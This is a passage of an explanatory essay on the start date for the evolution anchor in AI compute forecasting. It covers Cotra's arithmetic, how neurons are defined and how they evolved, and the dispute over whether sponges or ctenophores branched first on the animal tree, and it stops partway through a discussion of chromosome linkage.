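# When the First Neurons Evolved, and How the Date Changes the Evolution Anchor

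## Why does the evolution anchor need a date for the first neurons?

The evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation people would need to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It sets that amount equal to all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, the signalling cells in those systems, evolved. The unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic step in a computer; FLOP/s is the number of steps per second. The best-known version, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

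That total is a rate of computation multiplied by the time from the first neurons to the present. So the calculation needs a start date, and forecasters have used dates from about 600 million to 1 billion years ago.

### A soft upper bound

In 2020 nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure how much computation the training would take. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. The answer depends heavily on what counts as producing a brain. A single brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP from birth to age 32, and the anchor Cotra built on this figure has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP after her adjustments. Four more anchors combine the brain's processing speed with rules for how training computation grows with the size of a neural network, and their medians run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.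 The evolution anchor is higher than all of these. It is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train the model Grok 4, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% when she combined the six anchors. She gave 80% to the anchors that require less computing, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor's amount would fall short. She therefore thought it about 90% likely that this amount of computing or less would be enough with the algorithms of 2020.

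The figure serves as an upper bound because natural selection found human intelligence by blind trial and error, and engineers ought to be able to search at least as efficiently. Cotra thought they could do better, partly because ecology sets the size of animal populations, and nothing in ecology keeps them small enough to economise on computation. Survival in the wild is also a noisy test of intelligence, and an engineer could design a cleaner one. She also pointed to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, whose training used about 10²³ FLOP. She estimated that all the animals alive at one time perform more than that in a second, yet AlphaStar could do a good deal more than the first animals with neurons. Karnofsky therefore calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers. In a follow-up, *"Biological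 anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the whole method as a way of setting bounds, while agreeing with most of the specific complaints he has heard about it.

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call the bound soft, and it could be too low for at least two reasons. First, Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that neurons do nothing useful without a world to respond to, so anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate the world as well. He does not know how much computing that would add. A world as crude as the game Minecraft would add almost nothing to 10⁴¹ FLOP, but a planet with a realistic atmosphere could take vastly more. Second, evolution on Earth may have produced intelligence only by luck. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How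 Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that every intelligent species will find that evolution produced its ancestors, even if this happens on only a tiny fraction of planets with life. If Earth was one of those few planets, a single rerun with the same computing would probably fail.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that Cotra's overall forecast, centred on the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. He attributes most of the error to her assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. The anchors mattered much less, since he finds that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The evolution anchor is therefore of interest mainly as an upper bound, and its start date matters to the extent that it changes that bound.

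### The formula and its inputs

Cotra's formula has two factors:

*total computation = time since the earliest neurons × computation per second across all animals*

For the second factor she needed a typical animal and a typical number of them. She chose the nematode, a small worm. The best-studied species, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions at which neurons pass on signals, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, a little over one operation per synapse per second. For the number of worms she used a blog post, Tomasik's *How Many Wild Animals Are There?*, which gives 10²⁰ to 10²² nematodes alive at any time. Tomasik describes the figures in his table as amateur estimates. Cotra took the middle of the range:

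- 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10²⁵ FLOP/s
- 10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra uses nematodes to represent the whole animal kingdom. She estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but there are only about seven billion humans, so their brains together perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes. Humans have also been this numerous for a very short time, whereas Cotra thought it likely that the population of animals with tiny nervous systems had stayed much the same throughout. She therefore uses a constant rate, so a million years near the beginning adds as much to the total as the most recent million, although nobody has counted the animals that lived in that early period.

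Survey data support the nematode count reasonably well. A global survey published in *Nature* found about 57 billion soil nematodes for every human, according to NTU (2019), a university in Singapore. With 7.7 billion people alive that year, this makes about 4.4 × 10²⁰ soil nematodes, which is within Tomasik's range and about half of Cotra's figure. This total excludes marine nematodes.

The computation per animal is much less certain. In an earlier version of the calculation, which covered a billion years, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. They assigned a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons to each of 10¹⁹ insects and multiplied by ten to cover everything else, which gave 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, so their count implies 10²⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times Cotra's rate. A model with realistic electrical behaviour needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s,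 which would raise the rate another thousandfold.

Cotra treated these estimates as rough. She put probability distributions on the length of time, the population and the computation per animal, then allowed for a wide range around their product, extending further below it than above. The 10⁴¹ figure is the median of the resulting distribution. She said she had spent the least time on this anchor.

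Shulman and Bostrom start with neurons rather than with life itself because, they argue, engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, which may have taken much of evolution's effort. On this view, the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

Cotra starts from a nerve net, a nervous system spread through the body without a brain, with a few dozen cells wired together at random. She left out whatever came before true neurons, but acknowledged that a fuller calculation might have to include it. That omission was one reason she did not lower her estimate, even though she believed engineers could improve on natural selection.

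### Three lengths of time

For the date itself Cotra reasoned in two steps. Virtually all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared at about the time when animals split from the rest of the eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. She then looked up that split on TimeTree, a website that collects published estimates of when lineages diverged, and found about 600 million years. (What TimeTree gives now is a matter for the discussion of molecular clocks.)

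Anyone who checks the arithmetic will find that her derivation contains three different lengths of time:

| Cotra's figure | In years | In seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The date from TimeTree | 600 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| The time she multiplied by | 317 million | 1 × 10¹⁶ |
| The "~1 billion years" she mentions in passing | 1 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The most likely explanation is rounding. 600 million years rounds up to a billion years at the nearest power of ten, but the same span in seconds, 1.9 × 10¹⁶, rounds down to 10¹⁶. Each rounding is harmless alone in an estimate that spans many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but together they leave a gap of slightly more than a factor of three between figures that should be equal. The gap has caused some confusion. Ahuja and Schmidt restate Cotra's input as a billion years "or 1E16 seconds", which are not the same length of time. Alexander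 gives the total as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is ten thousand times Cotra's figure. No choice of date could explain a discrepancy that large.

The table shows where these figures fall on the geological timescale. Ma stands for million years ago, and the table omits the periods between the Cambrian and the Carboniferous.

| Period | Ma | Life and climate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tonian | 1,000–720 | Algae and single-celled eukaryotes diversify |
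| Cryogenian | 720–635 | Ice sheets reach the tropics at least twice |
| Ediacaran | 635–539 | Large soft-bodied organisms become common as fossils |
| Cambrian | 539–487 | Most major animal groups appear as fossils |
| Carboniferous | 359–299 | Insects and four-legged vertebrates live on land |

A billion years ago is the beginning of the Tonian, and 600 Ma falls in the Ediacaran. Cotra actually multiplied by 317 million years, which would start the count in the Carboniferous, when dragonfly-like insects were flying through forests. Nobody believes that neurons evolved that recently, and Cotra clearly did not either, so her 10⁴¹ comes from a shorter history than any she meant to defend.

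### Where neurons sit on the animal tree

The rounding is easy to correct. Cotra's choice of event is a harder problem, because the split between animals and other eukaryotes could have happened long before the first neurons evolved. Two of the five lineages of living animals have no neurons.

| Lineage | Living members | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponges | Bath sponges, glass sponges | None |
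| Ctenophores | Comb jellies: gelatinous marine predators, not close relatives of true jellyfish | Yes |
| Placozoans | Tiny flat animals that creep over surfaces in the sea | None |
| Cnidarians | Jellyfish, corals, sea anemones | Yes, in all but a few |
| Bilaterians | Animals with left and right sides, such as worms, insects and humans | Yes, in nearly all |

"Virtually all animals" is fair as a count of species, since most animal species are bilaterians. The date of the first neurons depends instead on the order in which the five lineages separated, and on whether the animals at each split already had neurons. Three terms from evolutionary biology make this easier to discuss.

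The *crown group* of any set of living things consists of their last common ancestor and all of its descendants, including extinct ones. The *stem lineage* is the extinct line that leads to that ancestor from the split with the group's nearest living relatives. The nearest living relatives of birds are crocodiles. *Tyrannosaurus* belongs to the bird stem because it is more closely related to birds than to crocodiles but lies outside the birds' crown group. Flight feathers arose partway along that stem, so dating them to the split between birds and crocodiles would place them tens of millions of years too early.

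The *sister group* of a lineage is its closest relative. The sister group of all animals is the choanoflagellates, single-celled organisms that filter bacteria from water. Biologists also use the term within the animal kingdom, for the lineage that split first from all other animals. The two candidates are sponges, which have no neurons, and ctenophores, which have them.

Cotra dated the neuron to the start of the animal stem lineage, when the ancestors of animals split from those of choanoflagellates. Nothing suggests that neurons already existed then. They could have appeared at any point along the animal stem, which may have lasted a very long time, or after it ended. If sponges split off first, the ancestor of all living animals may have had no neurons, and the first ones may have evolved later, on a branch that the other four lineages share. If ctenophores split off first and neurons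 arose only once, that ancestor must already have had neurons, and sponges and placozoans must have lost them. The split Cotra chose therefore gives the oldest possible age for animal neurons, which could be considerably younger. Whether 600 million years is the right age for that split is a separate question.

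## What counts as a neuron?

Identifying the branch of the animal tree where neurons first appeared requires deciding which cells count as neurons. This is easy in mice and flies but harder in sponges and placozoans. These animals have no neurons by the usual standard, but they have cells that release chemical signals using much of the same machinery as neurons.

### How a typical neuron works

A typical neuron has short branches that receive signals and one long extension, the axon, that carries a signal away. Like other cells, it keeps a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping charged atoms, or ions, in and out. The membrane contains voltage-gated ion channels, proteins that open when the voltage changes and let particular ions through. If incoming signals shift the voltage far enough, sodium channels open and sodium rushes in. That shifts the voltage further and opens neighboring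 channels, so a pulse travels down the axon without fading.

The axon ends at a synapse. The pulse opens calcium channels there, and the calcium causes vesicles, tiny bags of a chemical such as glutamate, to fuse with the membrane and empty into a narrow gap. In the receiving cell, a protein scaffold holds receptors opposite the release site. The chemical binds to them and changes the receiving cell's voltage, all within milliseconds. Biologists call the sending side presynaptic and the receiving side postsynaptic. Some neurons connect more directly through electrical synapses, which are pores that join two cells and let ions pass.

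Neurons also release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that they cut from longer proteins. A neuropeptide often leaves the cell away from any synapse, diffuses through the surrounding tissue and acts on whatever cells have the right receptor. This signaling takes seconds rather than milliseconds, but it is a major part of how brains work. Jékely (2021), in *The chemical brain hypothesis for the origin of nervous systems*, points out that almost every neuron in the mammalian neocortex makes at least one neuropeptide.

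### Four ways to define one

Electrical signalling is probably the property people most associate with neurons, but it is far too common to define them. *Emergence of ion-channel-mediated electrical oscillations in Escherichia coli biofilms* (2025) reports that bacteria living together in a film respond to light stress with synchronised changes in voltage. *Physiology and Evolution of Voltage-Gated Calcium Channels in Early Diverging Animal Phyla* (Senatore et al., 2016) describes electrical signalling in glass sponges. When too much debris comes in with the water, an electrical impulse runs through the sponge's merged cells and stops the beating of the flagella that draw the water in.

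A stricter definition requires synapses. Moroz and Romanova (2022), in *Alternative neural systems*, define neurons as secretory cells with distinct ends that connect through synapses, exert the highest level of control over an animal's behaviour and are capable of learning. This rules out everything in sponges and placozoans, as well as some cells that are readily accepted as neurons. Jékely notes that in the larval brain of the marine worm *Platynereis dumerilii*, many of the neurons that release peptides in response to what they sense have no classical synapses, and part of the ctenophore nerve net consists of neurons fused together rather than joined by synapses.

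*Multiple Origins of Neurons From Secretory Cells* (Moroz, 2021) gives a looser definition, describing neurons as secretory cells that specialise in actively conducting a signal in one direction and releasing more than one chemical. On this view, a neuron differs from a gland cell because it can signal to cells beyond its immediate neighbours without affecting every cell on the way. Moroz thinks the first neurons did this without synapses. Those cells would not be neurons under Moroz's 2022 definition, so his two definitions imply different dates for the first neurons.

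The remaining option is to define a neuron by its active genes, regardless of its shape. This could work because nearly all the cells in an animal carry the same genome and differ in which genes they use. But Moroz and Romanova point out that nobody has found a gene that marks all neurons across the animal kingdom. Researchers therefore compare hundreds of genes at once, and they have to start with cells already identified as neurons by other means. For example, in *Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution*, Najle, Grau-Bové and colleagues (2023) counted a gene as neuronal if its activity was at least double the norm in a quarter or more of the cell clusters already labelled as neurons or neuron-like. The genetic definition is therefore useful for comparing cells, but it can't settle a dispute about which cells count as neurons.

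The question of what counts as a neuron is not new. Moroz and Romanova quote an exchange from about sixty years earlier in which the zoologist G. O. Mackie asked his colleague G. A. Horridge where he drew the line between nerve cells and other conducting cells in ctenophores. Horridge compared the problem to taking stones from a heap. Four stones might still be a heap and two probably are not, but any cut-off is arbitrary.

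### Parts older than animals

Most components of a neuron existed before animals did. The best evidence comes from choanoflagellates, the single-celled sister group of animals. *Salpingoeca rosetta* has two types of voltage-gated calcium channel that animals also have, and *A governance of ion selectivity based on the occupancy of the "beacon"* (2023) shows that the structures of these channels in *S. rosetta* closely resemble those of human channels.

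Choanoflagellates also have much of the machinery for secretion. In *Choanoflagellates and the ancestry of neurosecretory vesicles*, Göhde, Naumann and colleagues (2021) mapped the vesicles of two species in three dimensions and found an uneven arrangement that resembles the sending side of a synapse. In *S. rosetta*, the vesicles gather at the two ends of the cell, as does synaptobrevin, a protein that helps vesicles fuse with the membrane in neurons. However, a cluster of vesicles doesn't show that the cell can release their contents in response to a signal, with the precise timing that distinguishes a synapse.

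Several proteins of the postsynaptic scaffold, including Homer, Shank and PSD-95, are also older than animals. It is unclear what they do in cells without synapses. Some important synaptic proteins seem to be missing from single-celled organisms. Biologists have not found synaptotagmin 1, the main calcium sensor for neurotransmitter release at synapses, or the proteins that form electrical synapses in any of them.

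The peptide machinery originated even earlier. Jékely describes experiments on the green alga *Chlamydomonas*, a very distant relative of animals. The alga has the enzyme that animals use for the last step in making many neuropeptides, and uses it to make a peptide that attracts mating partners.

Even coordinated movement doesn't require neurons. Colgren and Burkhardt (2025), in *Electrical signaling and coordinated behavior in the closest relative of animals*, gave *S. rosetta* a fluorescent protein that shows calcium levels. They saw cells stop beating their cilia and contract, with a pulse of calcium each time. In colonies, the pulses were synchronised and the whole colony contracted, which suggests that a signal passes from cell to cell.

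Sponges have genes that other animals use to build synapses, but having these genes does not mean that sponges assemble synapses. *A Post-Synaptic Scaffold at the Origin of the Animal Kingdom* (2007) reports that five postsynaptic genes are active together in one type of cell in the larva of the sponge *Amphimedon queenslandica*. This looked like an early version of the receiving side of a synapse. *Co-expression of synaptic genes in the sponge Amphimedon queenslandica uncovers ancient neural submodules* (2019) weakens this interpretation. It reports little evidence that the larva controls its synaptic genes as a coordinated set, and the small groups of genes that do work together are made up of genes that choanoflagellates also have.

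### The peptide-secreting cells of placozoans

Placozoans come closer to having neurons. A placozoan is about a millimetre across and glides on cilia. It has no synapses or muscles, but it crinkles, rotates or flattens when researchers add particular neuropeptides to the water. Its own neuropeptides come from scattered cells without long extensions.

Najle and colleagues studied these cells in four placozoan species. They separated the animals into about 65,000 single cells and sequenced the RNA in each one to see which genes were active. Then they grouped the cells by similarity and compared the groups across species. The peptide-secreting cells fell into fourteen types, which made up two-thirds of all the cell types in the body but only 11–17% of the cells.

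The fourteen types resemble neurons in several ways. Each type uses its own combination of regulatory genes, much as a nematode's neurons do. They also use most of the known genes for the presynaptic machinery and the enzymes that process neuropeptides. The team identified 60 small peptides by mass spectrometry and used the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 to predict which receptors they would fit. This produced 30 likely pairs, enough to sketch a network of which cells signal to which others, but laboratory experiments have yet to confirm the pairings.

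The postsynaptic half of the synapse is absent. No cell type in any of the four species expressed its genes as a set, and the peptide-secreting cells expressed very few ion channels. These cells can send and receive chemical signals, but probably with far less speed and precision than a synapse.

The way these cells develop is perhaps the strongest sign of a link with neurons. In many animals, a signalling system called Notch helps determine which cells in a sheet of tissue become neurons, and blocking it in a sea anemone produces more neurons. When Najle and colleagues gave placozoans two drugs that block Notch, the number of precursors of peptide-secreting cells rose. These precursors also use some of the same regulatory genes as the precursors of neurons in sea anemones and mice. These similarities in development are harder to dismiss than similar vesicles, which any cell that releases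 a lot of peptide might need.

Najle and colleagues then compared the placozoan cells with neurons and neuron-like cells in other animals, and worked out when each shared gene joined the neuronal set:

| Stage | Genes | Main functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared with ctenophore neurons or sponge neuroid cells | 46 | Not particularly neuronal |
| Common ancestor of placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians | 162 | Presynaptic machinery |
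| Common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians | 55 | Postsynaptic scaffold, long extensions, ion channels |
| Common ancestor of bilaterians | 48 | More specialised synapses and channels |

On this reconstruction, the sending half of the synapse evolved first, in cells that were not yet neurons, and the receiving half evolved later.

The order depends on two assumptions. The first is Dollo parsimony, which allows a gene to join the set only once but to drop out any number of times. If two lineages recruited the same gene separately, this rule would place it in their common ancestor and make the set look older than it is. The second is that placozoans branched off before cnidarians and bilaterians separated. The team tested this with data from 81 species and most of the results supported it, but another recent study made placozoans the sister group of cnidarians. If that study is right and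 cnidarians and bilaterians inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, then placozoans descend from animals that had neurons. Their peptide-secreting cells would then be remnants of a nervous system rather than precursors to one.

More recently, biologists have begun to find out what placozoan secretory cells do. Mayorova and colleagues (2025), in *Placozoan secretory cell types implicated in feeding, innate immunity and regulation of behavior*, located the different types in the body using probes for the genes of secreted products, and filmed the animals as they fed. Two of the types help to break down prey. A secretory cell type listed in a gene atlas is therefore not necessarily a signalling cell, so biologists have to check each type in the living animal.

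### The neuroid cells of sponges

Sponges feed through chambers lined with choanocytes, cells that beat a flagellum to move water and catch food in a collar of tiny finger-like projections. Other cells crawl about inside these chambers. In *Profiling cellular diversity in sponges informs animal cell type and nervous system evolution*, Musser and colleagues (2021) sequenced RNA from single cells of the freshwater sponge *Spongilla lacustris* and found 18 cell types, including the crawling cells, which they call neuroid cells. The genes for a synapse seemed to be divided between two of these types. The neuroid cells express presynaptic genes, and the choanocytes express genes for the postsynaptic scaffold and its receptors.

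Using X-ray and electron microscopy, the team then found that the neuroid cells contained vesicles and had arms wrapped around the collars and flagella of the choanocytes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sponge Genes Hint at the Origins of Neurons and Other Cells*, the researchers suspect that the vesicles release glutamate, and that the neuroid cells check the chamber for microbes and adjust how the choanocytes feed. The neuroid cells also use immune genes, which would fit with checking for microbes.

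Neuroid cells are good evidence that early animals could use synaptic genes in many kinds of cells, but much weaker evidence that sponges have a relative of the neuron. The contacts that resemble synapses appear to be temporary, and sponges lack some of the main ion channels that a neuron needs to fire. Other cell types in the sponge also use the presynaptic and postsynaptic genes. Moroz and Romanova regard neuroid cells as an invention of sponges, with no counterpart in other animals, because their overall gene activity is so unusual. The 46 genes in the table support this view, since so few genes connect neuroid cells or ctenophore neurons to the other animals, and those few have little to do with neurons.

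### Secretion or contraction

Biologists have two main accounts of how cells like these could have become a nervous system. One, Jékely's chemical brain hypothesis, starts with a small early animal in which some cells released peptides when they sensed something in the water. Other cells with matching receptors responded by contracting or by changing how they beat their cilia. Peptides suit this job because they are easy to make and vary. A chain of five amino acids has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. With enough different peptides and receptors, cells can form a complicated network without touching each other.

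Diffusion is slow over long distances, because the time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance. At the rate Jékely gives for oxytocin, a typical small peptide hormone, diffusing 50 micrometres takes about a second, a millimetre six minutes and a centimetre eleven hours. Placozoans avoid the delay by having many secretory cells scattered over their bodies. Larger animals needed another solution, and Jékely proposes that cells first grew branches to have more surface from which to release peptide. In this account, synapses came later, perhaps to connect cells of the same type so that they would all release their peptide at once, and only afterwards took over the direct control of muscles.

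The placozoan cells are the best support for this account, since they have the peptides and the presynaptic machinery but no branches or synapses. The worm neurons without synapses also fit, since they have more branches than other sensory neurons, as one would expect if the branches are there to release peptide. *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris* (2026) reports that *Hydra*, a small freshwater cnidarian, has about as many neuropeptides and receptors as animals with centralised nervous systems, and that they form a dense network that could connect all of its neurons. But *Hydra* also has synapses, so this finding shows that a simple nervous system can rely heavily on peptide signalling, not whether peptide signalling came before synapses.

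When Jékely wrote, nobody had found a neuropeptide in a sponge, so peptide signalling might have begun after sponges branched off. Researchers have since found relatives of some animal neuropeptides in genome data from both sponges and choanoflagellates. Their function there is unknown, but their presence makes it more plausible that peptide signalling began early.

Arendt (2021), in *Elementary nervous systems*, traces the rival account, which begins with movement, to Nikolaus Kleinenberg, who in the nineteenth century studied cells in *Hydra* that have a contractile fibre attached by a thin stalk. Kleinenberg suggested that the neuron and the muscle cell began as two ends of one cell and later separated. His contemporaries rejected this, and for decades most biologists pictured the first nervous system as a set of separate reflexes, each linking a sensory cell to a muscle.

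In the mid-twentieth century Carl Pantin argued that reflexes could not have come first, because a large animal has to change shape all at once. A sheet of contractile cells can pass a signal from neighbour to neighbour, but the contraction then spreads as a slow wave. Cells with long extensions carry the signal faster, so the whole sheet contracts together. L. M. Passano suggested that such cells came from an earlier network of cells that could both conduct and contract. Some of these cells then specialised in carrying signals and others in contracting. Arendt calls this the contractile network hypothesis.

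Jellyfish show that the proposed stages are at least possible. The muscular sheet of the bell can conduct a signal by itself, and in the same animal a nerve net sets the swimming rhythm and carries the signal faster. Arendt reports that in the sea anemone *Nematostella*, one group of neurons shares several regulatory genes with the muscles that pull in the tentacles, and another group shares a different set with muscles in the gut wall. Each group seems to be more closely related to its neighbouring muscle than to the other neurons, which is what one would expect if neurons and muscles had split from shared ancestors twice. This genetic evidence comes from only one species, though, and Arendt wants to see whether bilaterians and ctenophores have the same pairings.

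Arendt also finds evidence in vertebrates for a secretory origin. The neurons that control muscles share a distinctive combination of regulatory genes with the hormone-secreting cells of the pancreas, and both may come from ancient cells that sensed food and released peptides. So he doesn't choose between the accounts, and suggests that one nerve net may have evolved from contractile tissue and another from secretory cells, in different parts of the same early animal. Moroz, who strongly favours secretory cells, likewise describes the electrical and chemical accounts as complementary. They are also compatible because conducting a signal over a distance and releasing a chemical at the end are separate abilities, and a neuron needs both.

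### From signalling cells to brains

The definitions can be ordered by how early they date the first neuron. The table leaves out electrical signalling because that definition would push the date back to bacteria. It also leaves out the set of active genes because neurons acquired that set in stages.

| The first neuron was | It existed by the time of |
| --- | --- |
| A cell that signals with secreted peptides | The common ancestor of placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians, and possibly much earlier |
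| A secretory cell that reaches past its neighbours, with or without synapses | The common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians, and probably before synapses |
| A cell in a nerve net with synapses | The common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians |
| A cell in a centralised brain | An early stage of bilaterian evolution |

If ctenophores inherited their neurons from the same source as other animals, the second and third rows move back to an earlier ancestor.

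Cotra's evolution anchor fits the third row best, because it starts from a nerve net and assumes roughly one operation per synapse per second. By that measure, an animal with peptide-secreting cells but no synapses performs no computation. Starting the count with such animals would require a different way to estimate their computation, and the estimate would probably be very small because peptides act slowly. A count that began with centralised brains would start latest and leave out the nerve nets of jellyfish and sea anemones.

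## Did sponges or ctenophores branch off first?

Whether nerve nets are older than the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians depends partly on where ctenophores branched off the animal tree. Biologists mostly agree that placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians form a single group, which leaves sponges and ctenophores as the candidates for the first branch.

For more than a century, nearly everyone thought sponges branched off first. The review *Sponges or Ctenophores?* (2026) traces this view to the zoologist Ernst Haeckel in 1866. It fits the anatomy well, because sponges have no nerves, muscles or gut, and other animals could have evolved these later. But lineages can also lose complicated parts, and sponges have been evolving for as long as every other animal. Since 2008, the debate has mostly been about genomes.

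### A short window

If sponges branched off first, ctenophores and the remaining animals stayed a single lineage for a while. A mutation that spread in that lineage could still be present in ctenophores, jellyfish and humans but not in sponges. If ctenophores branched off first, the same period would have left mutations that sponges, jellyfish and humans share and ctenophores lack. Only changes that arose between the first two splits can show which tree is right.

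According to *What were the first animals?*, a January 2026 history of the dispute in Scientific American, the window may have lasted less than five million years, which is shorter than the time since humans and chimpanzees split. The lineages have since evolved separately for some 600 million years. At a steady rate, each would have accumulated at least 120 later changes for every one from the window, and many of the later changes occurred at the same positions and erased the earlier ones.

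A short window also means that some genes have a different family tree from the species that carry them. A population usually has several versions of a gene. If two versions survive through both splits, each lineage keeps one or the other by chance, so distant relatives can end up with the more similar copies. Biologists call this incomplete lineage sorting, and it means some genes may support the wrong tree even when analysed correctly.

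### From aligned genes to a tree

Researchers find the same genes in dozens of species and line up the protein sequences so that each column contains amino acids descended from one position in an ancestral protein. Then they choose a substitution model, which gives the probability that one amino acid will replace another over a given time. Software uses the model to calculate how probable the observed columns would be if a proposed tree were correct. This probability is the tree's likelihood, and the software searches for trees with high likelihoods.

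The resulting tree shows which species group together but not where the tree begins, which is called its root. To find the root, researchers add an outgroup, a set of organisms known not to be animals, such as choanoflagellates. The root is where the outgroup attaches. The dispute is over whether it attaches to the branch that leads to sponges or the one that leads to ctenophores.

### Long-branch attraction

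Ctenophore and outgroup proteins have both changed a great deal, so both groups sit at the ends of long branches on a tree drawn to scale. At a position that has changed many times, the amino acid is close to a random draw from those the protein can tolerate there, so two long branches will match at many positions by coincidence. If the model underestimates how often this happens, the software treats the coincidences as inheritance and joins the two branches, an error called long-branch attraction. Here it would pull ctenophores towards the outgroups, and so to the base of the animal tree, whether or not they belong there.

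Suppose 1,000 positions have changed so often that no trace of their history remains. If all 20 amino acids are equally likely at every position, two species will match at about 50 of them by chance. Most positions allow fewer amino acids. One buried inside a protein might allow only four, all of which repel water, and if all 1,000 positions are like this, the species will match at about 250. Under a model that treats every position alike, the extra 200 matches look like evidence of common ancestry. They could easily outnumber the real changes that occurred over a few million years.

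Researchers have tried several remedies. One is a model that lets positions differ. The best-known, CAT, sorts positions into categories, each with its own preferred amino acids, and works out the number of categories from the data. Another remedy is to drop distant outgroups, since their branches are the longest. A third is recoding, which merges amino acids that often replace one another into a few classes and ignores changes within a class. *Sponges or Ctenophores?* describes how these choices tend to affect the result:

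| Choice | Tends to put sponges first | Tends to put ctenophores first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution model | Very many categories of position | One category, or a few dozen |
| Outgroup | Close relatives of animals only | Distant relatives as well |
| Amino acids | Merged into classes | All 20 kept separate |
| Genes | Highly conserved ones kept | Highly conserved ones removed |

Everything in the middle column should reduce long-branch attraction. For several years, this was a strong argument that ctenophores only appear to branch first because of that error, and that careful analysis puts sponges first.

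### The back and forth, 2008 to 2021

In *Broad phylogenomic sampling improves resolution of the animal tree of life* (2008), Casey Dunn and colleagues placed ctenophores as the first branch, where textbooks had placed sponges. They sequenced genes from 29 species, and their final dataset covered 150 genes in 77 species. It was the first study of its kind to include ctenophores. A year later, Hervé Philippe and colleagues used a different dataset, of 128 genes, and again placed sponges first.

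The first complete ctenophore genomes supported Dunn's conclusion that ctenophores branched off first. Joseph Ryan and colleagues published the genome of *Mnemiopsis leidyi* in 2013, and Leonid Moroz and colleagues published that of *Pleurobrachia bachei* in 2014. The Scientist's *A New Basal Animal* reports that the *Mnemiopsis* genome lacked nearly all the genes for developing mesoderm, the embryonic tissue from which bilaterians make muscle, even though ctenophores have muscles.

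Ryan's team had also compared species by which genes they have, rather than by the sequences of those genes. Gene loss can mislead this method, because a lineage that has lost many genes can look as if it branched off before they evolved. In 2015 Davide Pisani and colleagues corrected the statistical model in that comparison and found that sponges came out first instead. They also found that under CAT the sequence data favoured sponges when the outgroups were close relatives of animals, and ctenophores when the outgroups were distant relatives, which is the pattern long-branch attraction would produce. In 2017 Roberto Feuda and colleagues combined CAT with recoding and again got sponges. Anthony Redmond and Aoife McLysaght got the same result in 2021 by allowing for differences between genes as well as between positions, and by recoding.

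The most serious reply came the same year in *Rooting the animal tree of life*, by Yuanning Li and colleagues, including Dunn and Antonis Rokas, an evolutionary geneticist at Vanderbilt University. They reanalysed the earlier datasets under common conditions and varied the number of categories in the model. With few categories, the analysis placed ctenophores as the first branch. As the number rose, the result became unclear, and with very many categories and only close outgroups, the first branch switched to sponges.

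Li's team then tested the models by cross-validation, fitting each model to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest. A model with too many parameters fits noise in the first part, which doesn't help it predict the rest. CAT, with its extra categories, predicted no better than C60, which has 60 fixed categories. The team also tried recoding with amino acids assigned to classes at random. These classes have no biological justification, yet they shifted the result towards sponges about as much as the standard ones did. This suggests that recoding may shift the result by discarding information rather than by removing a bias.

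These results weakened the case that sponges branched first but didn't overturn it. Sponges come first only when researchers use close outgroups, but a careful researcher would choose those anyway, so this isn't much of a criticism. A simpler model can predict amino acids equally well in cross-validation and still underestimate coincidental matches on the longest branches. *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life* (Spang and Pisani, 2026) contains some support for the sponge side, from a study of water bears in which an approximation of CAT fitted better than models with a fixed set of categories. Rosenzweig and colleagues, using machine learning, also found less conflict between gene trees and the species tree if sponges branched first.

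Spang and Pisani say that every new dataset has been able to support either tree, depending on the choice of species and model. More sequences of the same kind will probably not end the argument.

Researchers have therefore looked for single events that are unlikely to happen twice or to reverse. One involves *atp9*, a gene that fungi, choanoflagellates and most sponges keep in their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply energy. In ctenophores and the other animals, the gene has moved to the nucleus, which suggests that sponges split off before the move. But the matching sequence is short, and the gene could have moved separately in two lineages. A pair of gene duplications found in every animal lineage except ctenophores suggests instead that ctenophores split off first, but this is also limited evidence.

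### Genes that fuse and mix

Chromosomes offered many more events of this kind. In *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (2023), Schultz, Haddock and colleagues compared which genes share a chromosome in different species, ignoring gene order. These groupings change slowly, probably because an animal with one rearranged chromosome and one normal one is often less fertile. By one estimate, about 1% of an animal's genes move to another chromosome every 40 million years.

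The argument depends on what happens after two chromosomes join. Suppose one carries genes A to E and another carries V to Z.

- Separate: ABCDE and VWXYZ
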